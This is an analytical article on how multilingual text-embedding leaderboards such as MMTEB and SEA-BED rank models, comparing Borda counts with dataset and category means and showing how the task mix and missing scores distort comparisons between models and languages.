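The table shows the eight best multilingual models among the 12 that Enevoldsen and colleagues tested for MMTEB. The results date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all eight, but readers can still use them to compare the same models on three suites.

| Model | Borda rank and points, multilingual | Dataset mean | Category mean | Borda rank, European | Borda rank, Indic |
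|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 1 (1375) | 63.2 | 62.1 | 2 | 1 |
| GritLM-7B | 2 (1258) | 60.9 | 60.1 | 1 | 5 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 3 (1233) | 60.3 | 59.9 | 3 | 6 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 4 (1109) | 58.6 | 58.2 | 4 | 2 |
| multilingual-e5-base | 5 (944) | 57.0 | 56.5 | 5 | 3 |
| multilingual-mpnet-base | 6 (830) | 52.0 | 51.1 | 6 | 8 |
| multilingual-e5-small | 7 (784) | 55.5 | 55.2 | 7 | 4 |
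| LaBSE | 8 (719) | 52.1 | 51.9 | 8 | 7 |

(The totals suggest that the best of the 12 models on a dataset got 12 points and the worst got 1. That is one point more per dataset than in the formula above, which doesn't affect the order.)

On the multilingual suite, multilingual-mpnet-base ranks sixth by Borda count but would rank eighth by either average. It has 46 more Borda points than multilingual-e5-small, although its mean score across datasets is 3.5 points lower. The Borda lead is small, because multilingual-mpnet-base's average place per dataset is 6.7 and multilingual-e5-small's is 7.1.

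Such a disagreement is possible because the Borda count doesn't take margins into account. Suppose only two models are compared, and one wins by 1 point on three datasets and loses by 20 on a fourth. That model wins the Borda count 3 to 1, but its mean is 4.25 points lower. Something similar probably happened here. The mpnet model leads multilingual-e5-large by about 5 points in pair classification but trails it by much more in retrieval (39.8 to 54.1) and bitext mining (52.1 to 71.7). The low retrieval score would matter to a company choosing a model for search, but the Borda rank doesn't show it.

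The lead held by multilingual-e5-large-instruct depends much less on the mix. The model beats GritLM-7B in six of the eight categories with published averages, while GritLM-7B is ahead by 1.2 points each in retrieval and reranking. Those two categories make up 18% of the suite. If the category scores stayed the same, that share would have to rise to almost three quarters before GritLM-7B had the higher mean across datasets.

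### Language ability or dataset mix?

GritLM-7B ranks first on the European suite and fifth on the Indic one. The different mix of datasets could explain the change. Retrieval makes up 20% of the European datasets but only 9% of the Indic ones, while classification makes up 28% of the European datasets and 57% of the Indic ones. The change can't come from a different set of models, because all three suites tested the same 12.

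One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the models' category scores from the multilingual suite but weight them by the number of datasets each category has in the other suites. The table shows multilingual-e5-large-instruct's dataset mean minus GritLM-7B's, so a positive figure means multilingual-e5-large-instruct is ahead. The calculated column leaves out instruction retrieval, which has too few datasets to make much difference.

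| Suite | Lead calculated from category mix | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| European | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| Indic | 3.5 | 10.0 |

The European mix alone would hardly have changed the lead, yet GritLM-7B overtook its rival. The Indic mix explains only about one point of the nearly eight-point increase. The rest comes from scores within the categories, which depend on both the languages and the particular datasets. An easy news dataset in one suite and a hard legal dataset in the other could change the gap between models even if both datasets were in the same language.

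Several other results suggest that language is the main reason. GritLM-7B beats multilingual-e5-large in six of eight categories on the multilingual suite. On the Indic suite, it wins only in clustering and loses the other six categories, including bitext mining by 19 points and STS by 17, so no plausible set of category weights would put it ahead.

Enevoldsen and colleagues also plotted the ranks of the top three models against each language's number of native speakers. The two models built on Mistral 7B, GritLM-7B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct, performed worse and less consistently in languages with fewer speakers. The researchers attribute this to pre-training, because Mistral 7B was trained mostly on English text, while XLM-R, the basis of the larger e5 models, was trained on 100 languages. The later fine-tuning data were about equally multilingual for all three models.

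On the Indic suite, GritLM-7B ranks fifth by Borda count, sixth by dataset mean and seventh by category mean. Its drop from the top is reliable, but the difference between fifth and seventh place means little.

### One dataset as a whole category

The Indic suite has 13 classification datasets, four for bitext mining, two for retrieval, and one each for clustering, reranking, STS and pair classification. The single clustering dataset has a weight of one seventh in the category mean, as much as all 13 classification datasets together, but one twenty-third in the dataset mean.

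This affects how large the leader's advantage appears. On that clustering dataset, multilingual-e5-large-instruct scored 51.7 and multilingual-e5-large, the second-ranked model, scored 25.6. This 26.1-point gap accounts for 3.7 of the 6.5 points between them in category mean, but only 1.1 of the 3.8 points in dataset mean.

More recent results show the same effect. *Task-Conditional Flow Matching for Balanced Multilingual Text Embedding Adaptation* (Bhatt, S and Singh, 2026) further trains existing models for Indic languages and tests them on a 20-dataset version of the suite. One small model, Harrier-0.6B, improved from 29.09 to 50.12 on SIB-200, the only clustering dataset, and by no more than 4 points in any other category.

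This model's reported average rose by 3.59 points. The figures show that this is the dataset mean, although one table labels it "macro", which often means an average over categories. Clustering contributed 1.05 points (29%) of the gain. The category mean would have risen by 4.75 points, with clustering contributing 3.00 (63%). A reader who saw only the category mean could mistake a large improvement on one dataset for a broad improvement in Indic languages.

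The Borda count limits this kind of effect because the model gains only one point for each rival it overtakes on the clustering dataset, however large its improvement there.

### The Borda count depends on which models compete

A model's Borda count depends on the other models in the ranking as well as its own scores, while its averages depend only on its own scores. Adding a model can therefore reverse the Borda order of two others whose scores haven't changed.

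Suppose model A beats model B on three datasets and B beats A on two. With one point for each dataset won, A wins by 3 points to 2. Now suppose we add a third model, C, to the comparison.

| Datasets | Order | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two | B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 points to 6, although A still beats B on three of the five datasets. C comes directly below B every time, as a slightly weaker version of the same model might. A developer could therefore push its main model past a rival by also submitting a smaller one. This can happen without any intention to manipulate the ranking, since developers often release models in several sizes. Three versions of Qwen3-Embedding were in the top five in October 2025:

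| Model | Borda votes | Dataset mean | Category mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 39,573 | 69.46 | 61.09 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 39,368 | 68.37 | 59.59 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 39,364 | 70.58 | 61.69 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | about 39,100 | 69.45 | 60.86 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 37,419 | 64.34 | 56.01 |

In October, Gemini was four votes ahead of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with about 39,000 votes each. In a table that KaLM-Embedding published in November, with its own new model first, Qwen3-Embedding-8B was third and Gemini fourth. CodeSOTA's *Text Embedding Benchmark* reproduces the table, and both models have the same mean scores in it as in October.

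The new KaLM model could have caused the switch by itself if Qwen3-Embedding-8B beat the KaLM model on at least five more datasets than Gemini did. This is likely, because Qwen3-Embedding-8B averages higher than the KaLM model in four categories, while Gemini does so in only one, STS. Other models added between the two dates may also have contributed.

A new model can change the gap between two others by at most one vote per dataset, or 131 votes in all. No single new model could therefore have erased llama-embed-nemotron-8b's 205-vote lead over Gemini, but a lead of four votes was close to a tie.

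### Why the leaderboard uses the Borda count

Enevoldsen and colleagues chose the Borda count because Colombo and colleagues found in 2022 that it was more robust than averaging for comparing language systems. Its main advantage for MTEB is that it doesn't add up scores from metrics with different scales and floors, so rescaling one metric or subtracting the score for random guessing wouldn't change the ranking.

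The Borda count limits the effect of outliers. Babakhin and colleagues use this argument to defend their model's first place over Qwen3-Embedding-8B, whose mean score across datasets was 1.12 points higher. They say a few very high scores can raise a mean without showing that a model is good in general, and that the Borda count rewards consistency.

The NVIDIA team's argument is sound in principle, but its own results give it little support here. Qwen3-Embedding-8B had the higher average in classification, clustering, pair classification, retrieval and STS, which together contain 104 of the 131 datasets, so its advantage was not limited to one or two small categories. A few datasets within each category could still have produced that advantage, and checking this would require the individual dataset scores. The NVIDIA team also stood to benefit from the method that put its model first.

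The Borda count favors models that tend to finish ahead of the most others, while the dataset mean favors those with the highest average score on this particular set of tests. A user concerned about the harm from bad search results needs to know the size of the score differences, which the Borda count discards. Both methods need further rules to handle models with missing scores.

### The leaderboard in 2026

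The multilingual leaderboard ranked models by Borda count in 2025 and still did so in April 2026, when Microsoft released Harrier-OSS-v1-27B. The top three at that point, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*, are shown below. Harrier's means come from LLM Reference's *Harrier OSS v1 27B*, which calculated them by running the leaderboard's code on MTEB's results of 17 October 2026. The other two models' means are from November 2025.

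| Borda rank, April 2026 | Model | Dataset mean | Category mean | Zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harrier-OSS-v1-27B | 74.27 | 64.20 | 78% |
| 2 | KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B-2511 | 72.32 | 62.51 | 73% |
| 3 | llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 69.46 | 61.09 | 99% |

All three methods put Harrier first and KaLM second among these models. Third place depended on the method, since Qwen3-Embedding-8B had higher means than llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

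The zero-shot scores give reason for caution about the top two places. Harrier's score of 78% means that it trained on data from about 29 of the 131 datasets, and KaLM's 73% means about 35. Llama-embed-nemotron-8b trained on data from only one or two. The Borda count limits how much a model can gain on any one dataset, but it does little to limit the total gain when a model has trained on data from a fifth or a quarter of them. Schechter Vera and colleagues exclude models that trained on more than 25% of the evaluation data from their comparisons, which would remove KaLM but keep Harrier.

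Some developers now emphasise results on narrower benchmarks. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's newer models had the best results on RTEB, a retrieval benchmark, as of 30 November 2026. A retrieval benchmark doesn't have to weight retrieval against classification, but its average still depends on how many datasets it has in each language.

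## Why do average scores mislead when two languages are compared?

A model's average scores in Thai and Lao usually come from different datasets, so the gap between them depends on the tests as well as on the languages. To tell which language the model handles better, a user needs Thai and Lao tests of equal difficulty, and most benchmarks don't have them. A user can still compare two models in Thai if both have scores on the same Thai datasets.

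Published tables often put average scores for different languages side by side. *Steering beyond Language* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of getting embeddings from language models without further training, and reports one average for each of 18 languages. The English average covers 41 datasets in seven task categories, while the Malay average covers only two datasets, one for clustering and one for retrieval. Comparing the two averages would therefore tell a reader very little about the two languages. This doesn't undermine the paper's main result, which compares methods within each language on the same datasets.

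### Indonesian and Tetum

SEA-BED, the Southeast Asian benchmark, shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Ponwitayarat and colleagues ran 17 models on its 169 datasets and published the models' average score for each language in each task category. Indonesian, with about 200 million speakers, has data in nine categories, while Tetum, a language of East Timor with about 1.3 million speakers, has data in two.

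| Task category | Indonesian | Tetum |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 77.77 | 99.81 |
| Multilabel classification | 92.49 | – |
| Pair classification | 64.51 | – |
| STS | 61.04 | – |
| Clustering | 43.55 | – |
| Bitext mining | 75.65 | 45.75 |
| Retrieval | 72.71 | – |
| Instruction retrieval | 34.82 | – |
| Reranking | 69.28 | – |
| Category mean | 65.8 | 72.8 |

Indonesian leads Tetum by 76.7 to 72.8 on the two categories that both languages have, and by 30 points in bitext mining. Yet in the bottom row, Tetum is 7 points ahead of Indonesian and has the highest category mean of all ten languages.

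The Tetum classification score is also suspicious. It comes from a single dataset, drawn from MADLAD-400, a collection of web text in more than 400 languages. Ponwitayarat and colleagues say in an appendix that the dataset resembles a simple language-detection task. A model can recognise Tetum from its spelling and common words without representing a sentence's meaning. Gemma-SEA-LION-v3-9B-IT, a chat model in their comparison, must have scored at least 96 on this dataset, but it averaged about 1 or less on the three Tetum bitext datasets. Ponwitayarat and colleagues suspect that the high scores come from leaked training data or overlap with it, but the easiness of the task would be enough to explain them.

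Averaging over datasets instead of categories reverses the result. Tetum has three bitext datasets and one for classification, so its dataset mean is 59.3, against 74.2 for Indonesian. The figures in the paper's table of results by language are described as averages over task types, but they match averages over datasets. Tetum is therefore either 7 points ahead or 15 points behind, depending only on how the scores are averaged.

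### Splitting a difference into mix and performance

A simple calculation shows how much of a gap comes from the mix of categories. Let $A(l)$ be the mean score over all the categories that language $l$ covers, and let $A_S(l)$ be its mean over $S$, the categories that both languages cover. For languages $a$ and $b$,

$$A(a) - A(b) = \underbrace{A_S(a) - A_S(b)}_{\text{performance}} + \underbrace{[A(a) - A_S(a)] - [A(b) - A_S(b)]}_{\text{mix}}$$

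The gap between two languages' average scores can be split into a performance part and a mix part. The performance part compares the languages on the task categories they share. The mix part is how much each language's average rises or falls because of categories the other lacks. Demographers use a similar split to compare death rates in two countries when one has an older population.

For Tetum minus Indonesian, the performance part is 72.78 − 76.71 = −3.93. Tetum covers nothing outside $S$, so its mix term is zero. Indonesian's seven other categories lower its mean from 76.71 to 65.76, which makes the mix part +10.95. The two parts add up to Tetum's apparent lead of 7.02. Most of the mix part comes from instruction retrieval and clustering, where Indonesian scores are low and Tetum has no scores.

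The table applies the same calculation to the other languages in SEA-BED. Positive figures mean that the language is ahead of Indonesian.

| Language | Categories | Apparent lead over Indonesian | Performance | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetum | 2 | 7.0 | −3.9 | 11.0 |
| Malay | 5 | 2.7 | −1.9 | 4.6 |
| Thai | 9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Filipino | 6 | 1.6 | −1.8 | 3.4 |
| Vietnamese | 8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
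| Khmer | 6 | −3.0 | −6.4 | 3.4 |
| Burmese | 7 | −7.2 | −11.1 | 3.9 |
| Tamil | 6 | −7.2 | −7.3 | 0.1 |
| Lao | 5 | −12.9 | −11.7 | −1.3 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Judged by average scores, five languages appear easier than Indonesian, but only Thai and Vietnamese still score higher when the comparison is limited to shared categories. Malay's result depends on its retrieval score. Without retrieval, Malay would lead Indonesian by 4.2 points on the other four shared categories. Its retrieval score, 46.27, is identical to Tamil's even though the two come from different datasets, so one of them may be a copying error.

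The mix of task categories can also hide a difference between two languages. Malay's category mean is only 1.1 points above Filipino's, but Malay leads by 8.6 points on the four categories the two languages share.

The split depends on how the categories are weighted. If bitext mining counts for three quarters and classification for one quarter, as in Tetum's dataset mean, the performance part of the gap with Indonesian grows from −3.9 to −16.9. The calculation also can't estimate how well models would do at Tetum retrieval or clustering, because nobody has tested them on those tasks. If their scores there were very low, the true gap would be wider than either figure.

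When scores are averaged over models, Lao looks much harder than Indonesian, partly because of which models the researchers chose to test. The 17 models average 54 on the Lao datasets and 74 on the Indonesian ones, but several of them have little or no support for Lao. The model with the best Lao results, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, scores higher in Lao (83.9) than in Indonesian (79.5).

### Two datasets in one category can differ just as much

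Datasets within the same SEA-BED category often differ in difficulty, so the performance part of the split is often not a fair comparison.

For example, the average STS score is 16 points higher for Vietnamese than for Indonesian. Vietnamese has one STS dataset, a translation of the English STSBenchmark. Indonesian has a translation of the same test, on which the models average 75.65, and a second dataset with original human ratings, on which they average 46.43. On STSBenchmark alone, Vietnamese leads by 1.5 points, so nearly all of the 16-point gap comes from including the second Indonesian dataset.

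Subject matter has a similar effect in classification. Burmese scores slightly higher than Indonesian (78.8 to 77.8), although it trails by 27 points in bitext mining. SEA-BED's Burmese-only classification datasets are three collections of news articles and one sentiment dataset. The Indonesian ones include abusive posts, clickbait headlines, hoaxes and tweets that mix two languages. Sorting news by topic is probably easier than recognising abuse in slang, whatever the language.

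Classification datasets also differ in the score that random guessing would get. An accuracy of 75 with two equally common labels is halfway from random guessing to a perfect score, while 70 with 20 such labels is 68% of the way, so the lower score is arguably better. Even after this adjustment, some tests, probably including the Tetum one, are easier than others.

Dataset size affects scores on bitext mining and retrieval, because a larger set contains more wrong answers that resemble the right one. Ponwitayarat and colleagues cut their bitext datasets to 30% of their size and retested 13 models. Scores rose for 12 of them, usually by 4 to 9 points. The score of multilingual-e5-large-instruct went from 87.9 to 93.0. The paper says that all the models improved, but its table shows Gemma-SEA-LION falling from 15.3 to 3.2. The researchers think the smaller sets may have lost their hardest examples.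 A language with smaller bitext datasets could therefore score several points higher than another even if their embeddings are equally good.

Labelling errors limit the score a model can reach. If a tenth of the test labels in one language are wrong, a classifier that gets every text right will still score only about 90. By contrast, all 17 models scored 100 on the one Khmer dataset for multilabel classification, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which averages 30 in Khmer overall. That result doesn't show how well the models handle Khmer, but it raises the language's category mean. Without it, Khmer would trail Indonesian by 9.2 points on shared categories instead of 6.4.

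### What parallel datasets can and can't fix

A parallel dataset removes most of these differences, because every language has the same items, the same labels and the same number of wrong answers. SEA-BED's translated STSBenchmark covers nine of the ten languages. The table compares the models' average scores on STSBenchmark with their averages over all STS datasets in each language.

| Language | All STS datasets | STSBenchmark only |
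|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Indonesian | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| Malay | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Thai | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Filipino | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Burmese | 62.0 | 68.0 |
| Tamil | 52.5 | 67.8 |
| Khmer | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Lao | 59.1 | 59.1 |

When the languages are ranked by parallel scores instead of mixed averages, Indonesian moves from seventh place to second. Tamil rises from last to seventh, because its mixed average included another STS dataset that pairs Tamil sentences with English ones, on which the models average only 37. Lao and Khmer now have the lowest scores, which fits their weak results in bitext mining. This ranking is more believable than the one based on mixed averages.

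*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests language models both on sentences written for each language and on sentences shared across languages. For the grammar test, linguists wrote sentences on each language's own grammar, and the researchers chose the hardest ones. The Finnish and Thai sentences have no common scale of difficulty, so the scores can rank models within Finnish but can't show whether a model knows Finnish better than Thai. The translation test gives models the same English sentences to translate into 29 languages and back. Scores on that test had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of web text. This pattern would be hard to interpret if each language had its own sentences.

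Parallel texts also let researchers hold meaning constant. Lin and colleagues took 1,500 groups of translated sentences in 18 languages and embedded them with LLaMA-2-7B, a language model without embedding training. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence's vector was closer to the vector of an unrelated sentence in the same language than to the vector of its own translation. Separate datasets for each language couldn't have revealed this, because the sentences would have differed in meaning as well as language.

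The comparison works only if evaluators know which items correspond. According to *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a study of machine translation for 1,600 languages, most datasets for testing translation metrics use different source sentences for different language directions. Its own dataset gives every source sentence an identifier, whatever its language, so researchers can compare results on the same sentence across many languages.

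However, *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) points out that comparing languages takes more than translating a benchmark. The Lao score of 59 on STSBenchmark could reflect poor Lao embeddings, a poor Lao translation or both. People rated the English pairs, and two sentences that differ slightly in English may differ more, or not at all, in Lao. A parallel dataset also covers only one kind of test, so equal STS scores wouldn't show that search works equally well in both languages.

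The scoring method can also introduce bias. In a machine translation example from *XQ-MEval* (2026), three translations in different languages each contain one major error and so have the same human quality score, but the automatic metric COMET scores them notably differently. Averaging such scores across languages assumes a common scale that doesn't exist. MTEB's metrics are less vulnerable to this because they check a model's output against fixed labels or compare only the order of its similarity scores.

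Comparability also trades off against relevance. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the datasets covering the most languages also rely most on translation and are the least grounded in local culture. A parallel test can show that a model handles the same English-derived sentences better in Thai than in Lao, but not which group of users will get better results with texts they write themselves.

### How inconsistent are the models in SEA-BED?

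Ponwitayarat and colleagues conclude that no model performs uniformly well across Southeast Asian languages and task types, and describe a "language consistency problem". Which model ranks first overall depends slightly on how the scores are averaged. Multilingual-e5-large-instruct leads Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model about 14 times its size, by 1.7 points when languages are weighted equally and by 0.06 points when task categories are weighted equally. If datasets were weighted equally, Qwen3-Embedding-8B would lead by about 0.1 points. The e5 model does better when languages are weighted equally because its largest leads are in Lao, Burmese and Khmer.

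The next table shows the best of the 17 models in each language by dataset mean. The last column uses only the datasets that the researchers classify as human-crafted.

| Language | Datasets | Best model | Score | Lead over second | Best on human-crafted datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 70 | GritLM-7B | 80.5 | 0.5 | GritLM-7B |
| Thai | 55 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 81.5 | 0.4 | multilingual-e5-large-instruct |
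| Vietnamese | 41 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 79.0 | 0.1 | Three models tied |
| Burmese | 35 | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 78.4 | 2.2 | multilingual-e5-large-instruct |
| Filipino | 31 | bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 79.6 | 0.4 | bge-multilingual-gemma2 |
| Khmer | 22 | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 78.1 | 1.1 | multilingual-e5-large-instruct |
| Malay | 19 | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 84.6 | 1.2 | LaBSE |
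| Lao | 19 | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 83.9 | 0.6 | multilingual-e5-large-instruct |
| Tamil | 18 | bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 81.0 | 2.1 | bge-multilingual-gemma2 |
| Tetum | 4 | GritLM-7B | 69.7 | 0.3 | LaBSE |

Four different models rank first in at least one language, but six of the ten leads are smaller than one point. When the machine-generated datasets are left out, the top model changes for Thai, Malay and Tetum, and the Vietnamese lead becomes a tie. The rankings are therefore weak evidence that each language needs a different model.

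Larger differences between models are more convincing, because the models in each column were scored on the same tests. In Tamil, bge-multilingual-gemma2 beats multilingual-e5-large-instruct by 3.9 points, but in Lao it trails by 18. GritLM-7B is one point ahead of the e5 model in Indonesian and 54 points behind in Lao. An unusual mix of Lao datasets couldn't produce a gap that size by itself, because GritLM-7B trails the e5 model by only 24 points, averaged over the languages, even in its worst category relative to that model, bitext mining. Ponwitayarat and colleagues attribute results like this to training data, since GritLM-7B doesn't support Burmese, Khmer or Lao.

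The paper's claim that a single model's performance varies by language has less support. Its evidence is the average scores of multilingual-e5-large-instruct, which range from 69.4 in Tetum to 84.6 in Malay. The Tetum average comes from four datasets and the Malay average from 19, and the two sets differ in categories and difficulty. The paper reports scores by language and category only as averages over all the models, so readers can't use its tables to work out how much of the e5 model's gap comes from the mix of categories and how much from its performance. The paper acknowledges that coverage is uneven and that the Tetum data don't allow definitive conclusions.

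Average scores also depend on which task types a language is tested on. Two chat models built for Southeast Asian languages, Gemma-SEA-LION and Sailor2, score about 76 in classification, close to the best embedding models, but only 15 and 4 in bitext mining. This supports the claim that success in one category doesn't carry over to another. Models will also look more alike in a language tested mainly on classification, because all 17 score between 70 and 79 in that category, compared with 4 to 88 in bitext mining.

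The researchers also compare their ranking with MMTEB's as of 28 November 2025. Among the models in both rankings, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B fell from second place to eighth. Languages probably explain much of that drop, because the model averages about 75 in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese but only 30 in Lao and 44 in Khmer. Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from first place to second, but by only 0.06 points, which is too little to judge how well it handles Southeast Asian languages.

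## What happens when models have not been tested on the same datasets?

A model has a missing score when a dataset exists and other models have results on it, but that model doesn't. This differs from a coverage gap, such as Welsh retrieval, where no dataset exists and so no model has a result. If two models are missing different scores, their averages cover different tests, so comparing those averages raises the same problem as comparing Indonesian with Tetum.

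### Why scores go missing

One cause is the cost of testing a model through a paid interface, which means paying to embed every document in every retrieval collection. The provider can also change the model behind the interface, so a score added a year later may belong to a different model. Chung and colleagues point out that results for such models depend on trusting the provider to keep serving the same version.

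A model can often be scored on languages or text lengths it doesn't support, because the software can embed the text anyway, cutting it off at the model's limit if necessary. A model that can't handle Lao may therefore have a very low Lao score or none at all, depending on whether anyone ran the test.

Older models have no results on new datasets until someone tests them. The same can happen when MTEB's maintainers release a new version of a dataset to fix wrong labels or change the scoring. Other scores are missing because of clerical errors. In *Which retrieval task is missing?*, a Hugging Face discussion about the old leaderboard, a developer found that a model had no score on one retrieval dataset, although the developer had apparently run all 12 parts of that dataset.

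Missing scores are easy to fill in for small open models. According to SBERT's *Evaluation with MTEB*, the MTEB software can download a model's existing results and by default runs only the missing evaluations. Hugging Face's *Bekko Embedding* tests a new model on all 131 datasets of the multilingual suite and takes competitors' scores from the official results. Filling in scores is harder for large or expensive models, and may be impossible for a model that its provider has withdrawn.

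MTEB rebuilds its leaderboard every day from a public repository of results. Chung and colleagues describe this process in detail but give no rule for models with incomplete results. Under the basic Borda formula, a model without a score on a dataset outranks no other model on it, so it gets no points for that dataset unless the software assigns some. Users can avoid this problem by comparing only models that have results on every dataset in the suite.

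### Four simple responses

The table shows invented scores for three models on retrieval datasets in four languages. Nobody has tested model C in Burmese or Lao.

| Model | English | Spanish | Burmese | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 58 | 50 |
| B | 78 | 74 | 62 | 54 |
| C | 76 | 72 | – | – |

Each of the three models can come first, depending on what the analyst does about the two blanks.

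| Response | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores that exist | 66 | 67 | 74 | C |
| Drop incomplete models | 66 | 67 | – | B |
| Drop incomplete datasets | 78 | 76 | 74 | A |
| Count a missing score as zero | 66 | 67 | 37 | B |

Averaging only the available scores puts C first by 7 points, although it came last on both datasets it was tested on. Burmese and Lao are hard for all the models, but they lower only the averages of A and B because C was not tested on them. With those languages included, C would stay first only if it averaged more than 60 on them, which neither A nor B does.

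**Dropping incomplete models** makes the comparison fair for those that remain. HAKARI-Bench, another retrieval leaderboard, ranks only models that have completed every dataset in the scope the user selects. It uses small datasets, with roughly 50 to 200 queries and at most about 10,000 documents each, to make running all of them practical. But a user who needs only Spanish search can't see C in the full ranking. Narrowing the scope to Spanish would bring C back, but adding models can also change the order of the others, because HAKARI-Bench sorts by Borda count by default.

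**Dropping incomplete datasets** keeps all the models but leaves only English and Spanish, and A overtakes B. MMTEB did something similar in 2025 when it left instruction retrieval out of its category mean because few models supported it. Dropping datasets could make coverage gaps worse, since those with the most missing scores are likely to be in poorly supported languages. It also becomes less workable as the number of models grows. If 131 models each lacked a different dataset, the suite would have none left.

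**Counting a missing score as zero** gives C a mean of 37, probably far below what it would get if tested. The penalty depends on the scoring system, though. In their study of Slavic languages, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues give credit in each task category only to the top ten models, from 1 for first place down to 0.1 for tenth. They count an untested category as zero, but most tested models also get zero, so a missing score hurts a model only if it would have ranked in the top ten.

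An analyst could instead predict the missing scores. C is 3 points below the average of A and B in both English and Spanish. If the gap were the same in Burmese and Lao, C's mean would be 63.5, but the scores provide no evidence that it is.

### Ranking with every possible completion

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, propose a method that uses only the order of the models on each dataset. It has four steps:

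1. Rank the tested models on each dataset. If A beats B and nobody has tested C, the partial ranking is A, B.
2. Consider every complete ranking that keeps this order, and treat them all as equally likely. Here there are three: C, A, B; A, C, B; and A, B, C.
3. For each pair of models, calculate the share of these rankings in which the first model beats the second. The shares form a pairwise matrix. If neither model has been tested, each beats the other in half of the rankings.
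4. Add up the matrices for all the datasets. Each model's total against all its rivals is its Borda count, which can now include fractions.

The matrix for this one dataset is:

| Model | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 2/3 | 1.67 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | – | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | – | 1/3 | 0.33 |

C finishes in the middle, because it beats A in one of the three rankings and B in two.

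Listing every ranking would be impossible with hundreds of models, so Himmi and colleagues derive a formula for the shares. It has a simple form. If $k$ models have been tested, an untested model is equally likely to land in any of the $k+1$ positions around them. It therefore beats the model in place $r$ with probability

$$p = \frac{r}{k+1}$$

With $n$ models in total, an untested model's points on a dataset add up to

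$$\sum_{r=1}^{k}\frac{r}{k+1} + \frac{n-k-1}{2} = \frac{n-1}{2}$$

The first term covers the tested models and the second covers the other untested ones. The total is half of the maximum of $n-1$ whatever the tested models scored, so the method in effect gives every untested model an average result.

Himmi and colleagues illustrate this with ten models from XTREME, a multilingual benchmark with four task categories. They delete 18 of the 40 scores, and the table compares their method with averaging the remaining scores.

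| Model | Categories with a score | Rank by average | Rank by Himmi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| M3 | 4 | 6 (tied) | 2 |
| M2 | 4 | 6 (tied) | 3 |
| M1 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| M7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| M5 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| M4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| M8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| M6 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| M9 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

(The published ranking omits M6. The formula puts it ninth and reproduces the order of the other nine.)

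The average misranks the top two models. M7 ranks first because its only score is in sentence retrieval, where scores are high, although two other models beat it there. M4 ranks second with a single classification score that is only fifth out of seven. The new method corrects both errors, but it puts M5, which has no scores, ahead of four models that have scores. A leaderboard using this method would have to require a minimum number of results for each model.

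### What the experiments tested

Himmi and colleagues compared their method with averaging on four sets of published results: GLUE (105 systems), SuperGLUE (24), GEM (22) and XTREME (15). They deleted a random share of the scores, ranked the systems again and measured how well the new ranking matched the one from the full data using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 5% to 40% of the scores missing, τ was more than 0.10 higher for their method than for averaging.

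They found the same advantage with more than 131 million scores for individual outputs, such as single translations and summaries. In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, they multiplied the scores on one task by a constant. This increasingly disrupted the averages but left their own ranking unchanged, as it would any ranking based only on the order of the scores.

These results show that the method is more stable than averaging when scores disappear at random, but not that its rankings are more accurate, because each method's ranking was compared with its own ranking on the full data. The only alternative tested was averaging the existing scores, the weakest of the simple responses, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of considering all the possible rankings from the benefit of using ranks instead of scores.

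Himmi and colleagues also provide a margin of error for the share of datasets on which one model beats another:

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \delta}{2z}}$$

Here $z$ is the number of datasets on which both models have scores, and $\delta$ sets the accepted risk of error. One model is reliably better only if its share of wins exceeds 0.5 by more than $c$. With $\delta = 0.05$, $c$ is 0.11 for 131 shared datasets but 0.55 for five. Five shared datasets are therefore too few to show that either model is reliably better, since even a model that won all five would exceed 0.5 by only 0.5. The formula assumes that the datasets are independent evidence, which is doubtful when several use the same translated sentences.

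### Scores rarely go missing at random

The method assumes that a model's missing scores are unrelated to how well it would have done. The experiments deleted scores at random, which makes this assumption true, so they couldn't test it. When the assumption is false, missing scores can raise or lower a model's total, because the formula gives a model half of the available points on any dataset it wasn't tested on. The model gains points if it would have finished in the bottom half on that dataset and loses points if it would have finished in the top half.

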